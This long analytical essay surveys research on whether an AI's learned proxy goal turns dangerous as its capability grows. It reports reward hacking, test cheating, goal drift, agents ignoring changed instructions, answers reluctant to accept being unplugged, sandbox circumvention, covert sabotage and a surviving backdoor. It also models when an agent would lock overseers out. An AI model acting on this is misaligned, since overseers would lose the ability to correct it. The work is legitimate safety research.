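The experiment has an important limit as evidence for the capability-jump scenario. Every agent trained on a faulty reward, which the scenario doesn't require, so training itself encouraged the larger models to stop the car. Pan and colleagues also trained each size separately, rather than taking an agent that merged politely and making it more capable. Their results show that flawed rewards can become more dangerous when learners are stronger, but not that a proxy learned under a good reward would fail in the same way. Tree Gridworld is closer to the scenario because a single agent grew more competent and wiped out its forest, though the environment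 is much simpler.

### Stronger language models

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why reward hacking (earning a high score through a flaw in how people measure success) gets worse as models get smarter. They argue that rewards compress complicated human aims into a simple score, and that stronger optimization pushes models into the resulting blind spots.

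Recent comparisons of language models don't consistently show that pursuing a proxy harder makes the results worse. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Models that were more capable overall had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the difference appeared only on the hidden ones. Part of the improvement may be ordinary competence, since a weak model that can't build the whole program will fail the hidden tests whatever its goal is.

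*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking in programming, also found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at higher rates on ambiguous problems. The researchers couldn't rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks rather than declined.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some support to that suspicion. The researchers placed known opportunities to cheat in text-based games and tested five models. In most games, most models cheated more often on harder tasks. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Models that could remember earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started. People give stronger models harder work, so a model that cheats less than its predecessor on the same task might still cheat as often in actual use.

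*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained image-and-text models on two flawed rewards, one better than the other. Hacking decreased with model size and with the better reward, but the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with clean data, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. This is less alarming than the traffic result because the stronger learners exploited the flaws less.

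*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) offers the most informative comparison for the four-plan example. It gives agents a performance target that they can reach more easily by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. The paper compares a smaller and a larger model from each of two families. In 12.5% of cases, the smaller model in OpenAI's gpt-oss family behaved safely and the larger one didn't. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family showed the opposite pattern. In 16.2% of cases the larger model behaved safely and the smaller one didn't, and the reverse happened in only 1.2%.

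When a larger model did worse, it had read its tools' source code and found settings or undocumented features to exploit, while the smaller model had run the tools with their default settings and accepted the result. Larger models that did better had recognized what was wrong with pursuing the target and refused. Greater ability thus led models to find more plans like D in some cases and to judge such plans better in others. The pessimists and the optimists were each partly right, and the balance between the two effects differed from one family to the other. The researchers presume that the models within each family were trained the same way. If they weren't, some of the difference may come from training rather than size.

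### Whether larger models are harder to correct

Two other experiments found that larger models became more misaligned after the same kind of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models to write insecure code and measured how much their general behaviour deteriorated. The deterioration increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67), mainly because it was strongest in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The smallest models hardly changed, and GPT-OSS-20B improved.

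*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training that looks more harmless, in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned repeatedly from their own outputs. Misalignment increased more in larger models. Smaller models were already more willing to comply with harmful requests, so they had less room to get worse. The researchers attribute the trend partly to larger models being better at using information in their prompts, which strengthens their training signal.

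Both experiments give only indirect evidence on this question, because neither holds the goal fixed while capability rises. They suggest that a larger model can learn an unintended lesson more thoroughly, which would matter if it learns a proxy in training.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks instead how the effort needed to correct a model grows with its size. Canale models the effort to bring a given problem below a fixed level as *aN*^α, where *N* is the model's size. When α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, so it takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to size.

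Canale measured α in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It was −0.05 for false answers, so the largest models took about as much effort as the smallest. It was 0.48 for risky attitudes that a model states about itself, so a model ten times larger needs about three times the effort. That increase was steeper among the larger models. The estimate for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether scale helps.

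Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Corrective training that included the trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples, but the backdoor survived training without the trigger at four of the five sizes. A misgeneralized goal is more like the second case, because developers don't know which situation will expose it. However, a deliberately planted behaviour may not be a good model of one that arises by accident.

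In the same models, one problem can shrink with size while another grows. Canale cites a comparison in which a larger vision model relied far less on shortcuts from language (4.7% of cases, down from 27.5%) but showed more visual sycophancy (95.3%, up from 72.4%). Canale also proves that if total effort is a sum of several such power laws, a trend fitted to small models will underestimate the growth at larger sizes, because the fastest-growing problem comes to dominate. A reassuring average over today's problems could therefore mislead in the same way as plans A, B and C. Canale does not say whether this is happening in frontier models.

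### Whether failures would be coherent

The four-plan agent reliably picks the plan with the highest proxy score. Real models are less consistent, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that this should change what people expect from their failures. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias, as one would expect of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. If it gives a different wrong answer each time, its error is mostly variance. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

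The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, which had similar success rates. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

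In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which means the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

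Inconsistency is a serious objection to stories in which a model carries out a long, destructive plan. If a plan has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the plan only about 37% of the time, unless it can correct its mistakes. Inconsistency gives less protection when a single act is enough to cause the harm. An agent that chose plan D (worth −100) one time in ten and plan A (worth 10) the rest of the time would still do harm on average, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

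The measurements also come from tasks with a known right answer, where the goal in training and the intended goal agree. Hägele and colleagues say they would worry about a flawed training reward, because the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors disappeared. A proxy learned under a sound reward would belong to a different part of the bias, the model's average departure from its training objective, which they expect to shrink with capability. But such a proxy causes no errors while it agrees with the intended goal, so these tests would miss it, even in a model that would follow the proxy every time the two conflicted.

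Incoherence may also decline as developers improve their systems. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers to the same question reduced variance and left bias unchanged. They note that this is often impractical for agents, which usually can't undo their actions. But they expect other ways of correcting errors to help too. Developers have a strong commercial reason to find them, because the unreliability that would spoil a long destructive plan also stops an agent from finishing a customer's long task.

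## How capability can rise while the goal stays the same

The agent that went from plan A to plan D kept its goal because the example assumed it would. In a real system, whatever raises capability may also change the goal. The four routes to higher capability differ a lot in how likely they are to do this, and in whether anyone tests the system again afterward.

| Route | What grows | Do the weights change? | Does anyone usually test again? |
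|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Knowledge, depth of planning, length of task | Yes, all of them | Yes, before release |
| Scaffolding | Options, length of task | No | Developers test their own scaffolding, but seldom their customers' |
| Inference compute | Depth of planning | No | Sometimes, at several reasoning lengths |
| Deployment learning | Knowledge and skill | Only if the system updates them | Rarely |

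### Larger models

A larger model trained from scratch starts with fresh weights, so it doesn't inherit its predecessor's goal. Training has to select a goal again at the higher level of ability, which is why Hebbar's objection is strongest in this case. If plan D is available in training, the model will probably try it, lose reward and learn to avoid it. The danger is limited to harmful plans that the model can carry out in the world but couldn't try in training.

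The successor could still learn the same proxy independently, because developers reuse much of their data, many of their tasks and often their scoring methods. If coins were the only gold things in the old training environment, a larger model trained there gets no more evidence about which goal to learn than the smaller one did. A blind spot in a reward model likewise affects every model trained with it. Some errors do recur and even increase with model size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that larger models sometimes showed more social bias and gave more false answers. But these are errors rather than goals, and there is little direct evidence that proxies pass from one generation of models to the next.

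Releases also differ in more than size. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the later stage of training.

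Reinforcement learning shapes a model's goals as well as its skills. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as teaching models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. More reinforcement learning therefore gives developers another chance to correct a proxy, but it could also introduce a new one.

OpenAI's chief scientist thinks later training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). If that's right, a better pretrained model could make an existing reinforcement-learning recipe much more powerful without changing what it rewards. This is probably the most plausible way for a proxy to carry over from one model to the next.

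### Scaffolding

Scaffolding changes what a model can do without changing its weights, so any proxy stored in the weights remains. A model that could only recommend a payment can make one once it has access to a bank account, and a model with a memory file can continue a project for weeks.

Running many copies can also make a rare plan likely to appear. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proposing plan D on any attempt. If the software runs 100 copies and carries out the plan with the highest proxy score, the chance that at least one copy proposes D is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the software instead carries out the plan that most copies propose, it will almost never choose D. Testing a single copy wouldn't distinguish these two systems.

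Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, saw capabilities accelerate on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth is based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such constrained conditions. If so, some of newer models' abilities may appear only with scaffolding that gives them tools and room to retry, and a test without it would underestimate what the deployed system can do.

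Each new tool can also bring risks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that agents built on leading models of the time created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. When the agents looked for tools online, they failed to spot and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. These failures reflect carelessness rather than the pursuit of a proxy, but testing the model without its tools would have missed them.

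Scaffolding usually includes written instructions, so the whole system's goal can change even when the model's weights stay fixed. A customer who tells an agent to "maximize sign-ups" has given it a new objective, and if it then spams people, the instruction may be at fault. To blame a learned proxy, one would have to show that the model had the same tendency under other instructions.

### Longer reasoning

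An agent that plans three steps ahead will not find a plan that takes ten. If it can reason for longer, it may find plans that training neither rewarded nor punished, even though its weights have not changed since developers approved them.

Gema and colleagues studied how longer reasoning affects nine models, most of them from 2025. In one setup they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In another, each model answered the same question five times, and they compared its shorter and longer attempts. They mostly used tasks they had designed to expose problems, since accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high.

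One of the tasks was to count two pieces of fruit in a question padded with irrelevant mathematics. With five such distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer. Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. The best predictor was hours of study, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely fixed this.

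The extra reasoning made the models worse at these tasks, so the results don't show a capability jump. They are closer to the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found in long attempts, though the grades task looks a little like a model shifting from the intended feature to a proxy.

The researchers also gave the models 15 sets of questions about safety. One set was about how a model would feel if its developers unplugged it. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being unplugged fell from 60% to 47%. The share for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71% to 72%. Sonnet 4's longer answers often described a reluctance to stop existing, and often also included questions about whether that reluctance was real or simulated.

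This is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes models resist shutdown, because the models were choosing between two written answers and no actual shutdown was at stake. Most of the other safety results were flat or noisy. On some questions about accepting correction, several models did worse with reasoning than without it, but reasoning longer made little further difference.

Longer reasoning caused hardly any decline on an older set of tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Size and reasoning length apparently expose different weaknesses, so a developer who has tested models of many sizes can't assume that they will behave the same way when they think for longer. To test the scenario directly, researchers would give a model with a known proxy extra time to reason and see whether it finds a harmful plan. Gema and colleagues didn't try this.

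### Learning after release

A deployed agent can accumulate notes, past conversations and records of what worked. The scenario applies only if the agent's goal stays the same while this happens, but early experiments suggested that the goal would often change.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, then gave it news stories and emails that favoured the other aim. Their main measure of "goal drift" is how much this pressure lowers the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, is a drift of 0.2.

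With a prompt that simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions had scores of 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful prompt reduced drift considerably. The best agent, a scaffolded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text that models process). All four models drifted to some extent.

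Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

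A fault could pass this way between models that share no weights. For example, a company might switch a long-running agent to a better model and keep its history, and the new model would then inherit a record of bad decisions along with the work.

Menon and colleagues point out that steadier goals also have a drawback, since agents that resist drift may be harder to correct. In one experiment, they had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make minimizing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet 4.5 usually did too when it could reason at length.

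The agents that kept investing for profit openly acted against a correction, as the scenario predicts on a larger scale, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those models had ignored the change or just hadn't noticed it. Extra reasoning made Sonnet 4.5 easier to correct, whereas it had made Sonnet 4 less willing to accept being unplugged. All these goals came from prompts, so the experiments don't test whether a proxy learned in training would be much more stable.

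Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when its assigned task stays the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. With those notes and no change to its weights, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 paper, also found that safety declined as agents with fixed weights stored experience from web and household tasks.

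Another experiment by Shao and colleagues is closer to the scenario. They gave agents records of past actions and the feedback on them, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. One customer-service agent had records in which refunds had received good feedback, and it started offering refunds that nobody had asked for. Leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of users or the business, in more than 60% of cases.

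If the refund agent had wanted good feedback all along, it only learned from its memory a new way to get it. That would be a case of a harmless proxy becoming harmful as the agent learned more. But the agent may instead have acquired the goal of getting good feedback from its memory. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show how often such memories would arise naturally, because the researchers wrote them by hand in the main version.

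Updating the weights makes it even harder to say that the goal stayed the same. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on data they had generated became steadily less safe. An agent that learned to use a computer this way lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and started clicking on phishing sites. *Alignment Tipping Process*, a 2025 paper, describes agents that learn to break their rules because doing so is repeatedly rewarded, and groups of agents in which rule-breaking spreads by imitation. In these cases, as in emergent misalignment, experience changes what the agent is disposed to do.

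The clearest cases of deployment learning are therefore those where an agent gains factual knowledge through its notes. If Byrnes is right that notes can't replace learning that changes the model itself, notes can only make an agent so capable.

### Why ability might rise suddenly

A steady rise gives overseers time to react. There are two main reasons to think a rise could instead be abrupt.

One missing skill may hold back many others. Suppose a task needs five independent skills. A model succeeds at four of them 95% of the time and at the fifth only 5% of the time, so it completes the task about 4% of the time. If the fifth skill also rises to 95%, the model completes the task about 77% of the time. It also gets better at every other task that depended on the fifth skill, even though only one skill has improved.

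The missing skill might be the model's understanding of its own situation, including how its training and deployment work. A model that gains this understanding can plan much better with the abilities it already has. But it can also start to game its training, so this mechanism fits the scenario best when the missing skill is more ordinary, such as keeping track of a long plan.

Second, a new input may unlock ability the model already has. A few worked examples in a prompt can make a model much better at a task without further training. More speculatively, an explanation of how to reason in some field could let a model do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it previously needed for a day's worth. Notes that gradually build up in the model's memory could have the same effect once they reach some critical point. Alignment training has usually ended by the time the model receives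 such inputs.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small language models lacked it and large ones had it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

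Suppose a task has 32 steps and a model must get every one right to succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed less than 0.1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. Its skill at each step has grown smoothly, but someone who looks only at finished tasks will see almost no successes and then a sudden jump.

This explained many of the early examples, though probably not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

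Recent tests of hacking ability have raised the question again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated company networks for models to attack, including one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. Completing the whole attack was a new ability, but the average number of steps completed was 22, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

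The change was much larger on AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public might not be able to get the same results.

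The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looks less absolute on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two on a set of graded challenges with real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". On a separate set of tests that require a complete attack, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

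Schaeffer and colleagues' point still applies, because "never" became "always" partly because Zero Energy is a single test with an all-or-nothing result. That artefact explains why people were surprised, but the smoother measures also show very large gains between two successive models. An all-or-nothing score can also be the right one for safety, since a successful break-in to a company's network would do just as much harm if the previous model had nearly managed it.

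### How fast capability is rising

OpenAI has published the pretraining losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If the losses are calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has grown by about 17% a year since.

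It isn't clear that the faster pace will last. In a comment in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, gw (2026) argues that the break fits what people already knew about OpenAI. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of research and unused computing power at about the same time. Mowshowitz reports a suspicion that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts it, while noting that OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

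Broader measures of ability haven't shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If so, a better pretrained model may have abilities that don't show until someone finds out how to make its longer reasoning useful. In that case, a missing skill would be holding back others.

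Companies can also speed up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's progress on an index combining many tests roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic's speedup therefore isn't a sign of AI accelerating its own development.

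If gw's and nostalgebraist's explanations are right, runaway growth is less likely, but a company can still make several years' worth of progress in a few months when a blocked method starts to work. A jump of that size could be enough for the capability-jump scenario even if no lasting trend followed.

### Jumps between releases and jumps within one system

The best-measured jumps, including the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, happened between releases, when the developer can train and test the new model in private, as Carlsmith suggests. OpenAI tested an upcoming Astra model this way and said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. The company defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security more heavily.

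Such tests can show that capability has jumped, but not which goal the new model has learned. AISI's test didn't show this either, since the models were supposed to break into the network. These jumps are strong evidence for the scenario's third condition, but they give little support to the idea that an old proxy survived, because training selected each new model's goals at its new level of ability.

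Within one deployed system, by contrast, the weights often stay the same, so the proxy probably does too, but there is much less evidence of such large jumps in capability. More computation can clearly improve a model's results, which is why AISI plots each model's progress through The Last Ones against the number of tokens it has used, up to 100 million. A test that stopped at one million tokens could be a poor guide to what the same model might do for a customer with a larger token budget.

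A system can also change during a single task. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineering professor Daniel Alabi comments on a test in which OpenAI assessed its model's intent only at the start. He says a model can gain new capabilities during a long task. Each change should prompt people to reassess what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue.

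This advice is sensible for large changes, such as access to a new tool, but it's harder to apply to an agent that writes itself notes every few minutes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 survey, illustrates the problem with hypothetical figures. If an agent loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules each time it updates itself, no single update looks alarming, but after 50 updates it has lost about 40%. Real losses might level off or reverse. But people could miss the decline if they compare each version only with the one before it, so it's more useful to compare it with the last version that was thoroughly tested.

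## When the conflict becomes open, and whether tests could show it beforehand

A model that starts on a harmful plan might still stop when its overseers tell it to. The conflict becomes open only if the model rates resisting above stopping, and a short calculation shows how a gradual rise in ability can cause it to do so.

### Why overseers become an obstacle

While the agent with four plans can carry out only A and B, its overseers don't hinder it, because they approve of A. Later it becomes able to carry out D, which scores 30 on its proxy and does serious harm. The overseers would want to stop D, so they are now an obstacle to the agent's best plan, even though its goal doesn't involve them.

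Suppose the overseers would notice D and stop it with probability 0.2. If the agent accepts oversight, D is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 to it on average. It could instead resist openly, for example by locking the overseers out of the system. The agent gets the full 30 if resistance succeeds, which happens with probability *q*, and nothing if it fails. Resisting is therefore worth 30*q* on average, which is more than 24 once *q* exceeds 0.8.

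Suppose the agent gets steadily better at resisting, so that *q* rises smoothly from 0.7 to 0.9. Resisting is worth 21 at 0.7, so the agent always accepts oversight, but it is worth 27 at 0.9, so the agent always resists. Overseers who counted acts of resistance would have found none at 0.7, 0.75 or 0.79. Finer scoring smoothed out many of the sudden jumps in the dispute over emergent abilities, but it wouldn't help here because the choice itself changes in one step. Measuring *q* directly would help. Overseers could ask the model to get past its restrictions in a contained setting and count how often it succeeds.

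The 30 cancels out of the comparison. If overseers stop the plan with probability *p*, resisting pays off when *q* > 1 − *p*. When the agent first resists, *q* is only just above this threshold, so the overseers defeat it with a probability of about *p*. Overseers who would have stopped the plan 20% of the time face resistance once *q* passes 0.8, and they lose about 80% of first confrontations. Stricter overseers, who would have stopped it 60% of the time, face resistance once *q* passes 0.4, but they win about 60% of the time. In this simple model, strict oversight makes the conflict start earlier, when people are more likely to win. A large capability jump removes that advantage, since *q* might go from 0.3 to 0.9 between one test and the next.

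The example assumes that the agent has no other plan to fall back on, that failed resistance costs it nothing, and that it places no value on obedience. Changing these assumptions moves the threshold:

| Change to the example | Value of accepting oversight | Resisting pays when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.80 |
| If overseers stop D, the agent can still carry out A | 26 | 0.87 |
| Failed resistance costs the agent 30 | 24 | 0.90 |
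| The agent gets 3 for accepting oversight | 27 | 0.90 |
| The agent gets 6 for accepting oversight | 30 | Never |

The last two rows also cover obedience. An agent whose dislike of disobeying is worth 3 to it has the same threshold as one that gets 3 for cooperating. Developers could supply the benefit of cooperating themselves. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that they consider giving models what they want when it is easy to provide, such as a high score from a grader, as long as nobody catches the model behaving dangerously. It argues that refusing such requests needlessly makes a cooperative situation adversarial.

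The extra value an agent places on obedience has to grow with the stakes to keep ruling out resistance. If a capability jump makes the plan worth 300 instead of 30, accepting oversight is worth 246, including the extra 6 for obedience, and the agent resists once *q* exceeds 0.82. The same 6 ruled out resistance when the plan was worth 30, but now it hardly matters. This arithmetic doesn't apply to an agent that uses obedience as a filter on its options, as Carlsmith's honest AI uses honesty.

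The example also assumes that the agent knows *q* and always acts on it. An overconfident agent would resist too early and usually fail, which would warn its overseers. An agent whose estimate varied from one attempt to the next would sometimes resist while the true *q* was still 0.7, so overseers would see the rate of resistance climb gradually instead of jumping. The incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured could provide this kind of warning.

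Finally, if hiding its plan works more often than fighting, an agent that weighs its options will hide it, and the conflict won't be open. Open conflict is more likely when hiding is harder than fighting, or when the agent doesn't think about how people will react. There is some evidence of the latter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model occasionally tried to get around restrictions that blocked its task, and that the attempts the company detected were never subtle and often failed. But models differ. In simulations of work at an AI company, Anthropic found covert sabotage and, in several other models, unauthorized interventions that the models disclosed.

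### Latent and absent conflict

Below the threshold, the agent may accept oversight because the conflict is latent, meaning that it would have resisted at any time if it had stood to gain. Or there may be no conflict, because the agent hasn't worked out that plan D exists and so has had no reason to think of resisting.

An agent whose conflict with its overseers is latent or absent is not scheming. An agent in latent conflict accepts oversight because that currently gets it more of what it wants, though it would ignore its overseers if it could get away with it. If there is no conflict, the agent has no strategy towards its overseers.

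Developers could reveal latent conflict by asking a model what it would do if nobody could stop it. A model with nothing to hide might answer that it would go ahead against their wishes. But the model would have to predict its own behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances, and models are unreliable at this, as the chatbots that encouraged users' delusions showed. AISI (2026) found a similar gap between words and actions in Anthropic's Mythos 5, which attacked a target in a test although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked.

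The model must also answer without considering how developers will use its answer. If it realizes that an honest answer will lead them to change its goal, it has a reason to lie, and once it lies, the latent conflict has become active concealment. Developers therefore have the best chance of an honest answer before the model understands why they are asking.

Questioning the model helps much less when there is no conflict yet, because the model can truthfully answer that it has no intention of acting against its overseers. Developers could describe plan D and ask whether the model would carry it out, but they would have to think of D first, and the question might give the model the idea.

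*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* doubts that dangerous thoughts would arrive so suddenly. It argues that current models aren't smart enough to keep scheming out of their written reasoning, yet nobody has seen them scheme to take over the world, even though the idea is in their training data. It therefore questions why they would start later. This objection is good for acts that people have written about extensively, such as an AI seizing control. If a model has read thousands of such stories and never considers acting one out, the reason isn't just that it lacks the idea. The objection is weaker for plans that depend on local details, like loosening the safety thresholds of a particular electricity grid, which a model would only think of once it was running the grid.

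The premise about written reasoning is also less certain than it was. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview was considering how a grader would score its work, though there was no sign of this in its written reasoning.

### What a model reveals under an honest test

Carlsmith distinguishes between two ways of testing for a bad goal. A trap deceives the model, for example about whether now is a good time to escape, and a sufficiently advanced model might see through it. An honest test sets up the model's real options so that revealing its goal is its best strategy. To find out whether a model just wants high scores, testers could give it actual control over the process that scores it and see what it does. (Persuading the model that the offer is genuine may be hard, especially if the same developers also set traps.)

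Carlsmith argues that models which aren't gaming their training should respond well to testing, and he divides them into three cases.

A model may lack situational awareness, meaning it doesn't understand its own circumstances well enough to game its training. This case worries him least, because such a model knows too little about the world to gain power or deceive people effectively.

A model may understand its situation but care only about the current episode. Carlsmith imagines developers who train a model to help with scientific research but get one that follows its curiosity even when this conflicts with being harmless and honest. If testers give it a harmful way to satisfy its curiosity, it will take it, even if it knows it will get a negative reward and that training may give its successors different goals. It doesn't care about later episodes, so it has no reason to protect its goal.

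People disagree about how a model would behave in tests if it understood its situation and wanted to satisfy its curiosity for all time. Many assume it would reason, like a schemer, that people would shut it down or change its goal if it gave in to its curiosity now, so it would behave well and wait. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only once he had given them his power. Carlsmith isn't sure the model would reason this way, since gaming its training may be a poor way of reaching its goals. If it doesn't game its training, he thinks it will plausibly follow its curiosity in tests as well.

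He allows for exceptions. A model might ignore its scores most of the time but still misrepresent its goals whenever someone asks about them, and he treats such a model as equivalent to a schemer. Even a model that cares only about the episode might deceive people if it expected them to shut it down partway through. The longer the episode, the more this resembles long-term scheming.

An honest test suits latent conflict particularly well because testers can change which action best serves the model's goal, without waiting until the model can defeat the real restrictions. They can leave a password where the model can find it on an isolated system, which might raise *q* from 0.7 to 0.9 there, and see whether the model now locks them out. The result previews how a more skilled model with the same goal might behave.

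The preview covers only acts that the model can already perform, with or without such help, or can at least think of. If thinking of plan D takes better planning than the present model is capable of, no password will make the model choose it. Testers can offer D only if they have thought of it themselves, and a capability jump matters most for the plans that neither the testers nor the model has thought of yet.

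This limit matters for models that might seek a takeover only later. Carlsmith concedes that new options, distance from training or reflection on its goals could lead a model to do this, and he notes that none of these requires the model to become more capable after training.

Each possibility calls for a different test. New options are the easiest to imitate, since testers can give the model a real tool in a contained setting. Testers can also give a model time to reflect by letting it reason at length about its own aims before it acts, though the results on being unplugged suggest that the effect would vary across models. Distance from training is the hardest to test, because testers can only build situations they have already imagined.

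Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that such models probably won't hide their abilities or sabotage safety work while people still control them. His lower bar for alignment also makes testing more feasible, but people still have to decide which tests to run and be willing to pay for them. And if a model fails, training it on that failure might produce a schemer, in which case the test would have worked only once.

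### Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview

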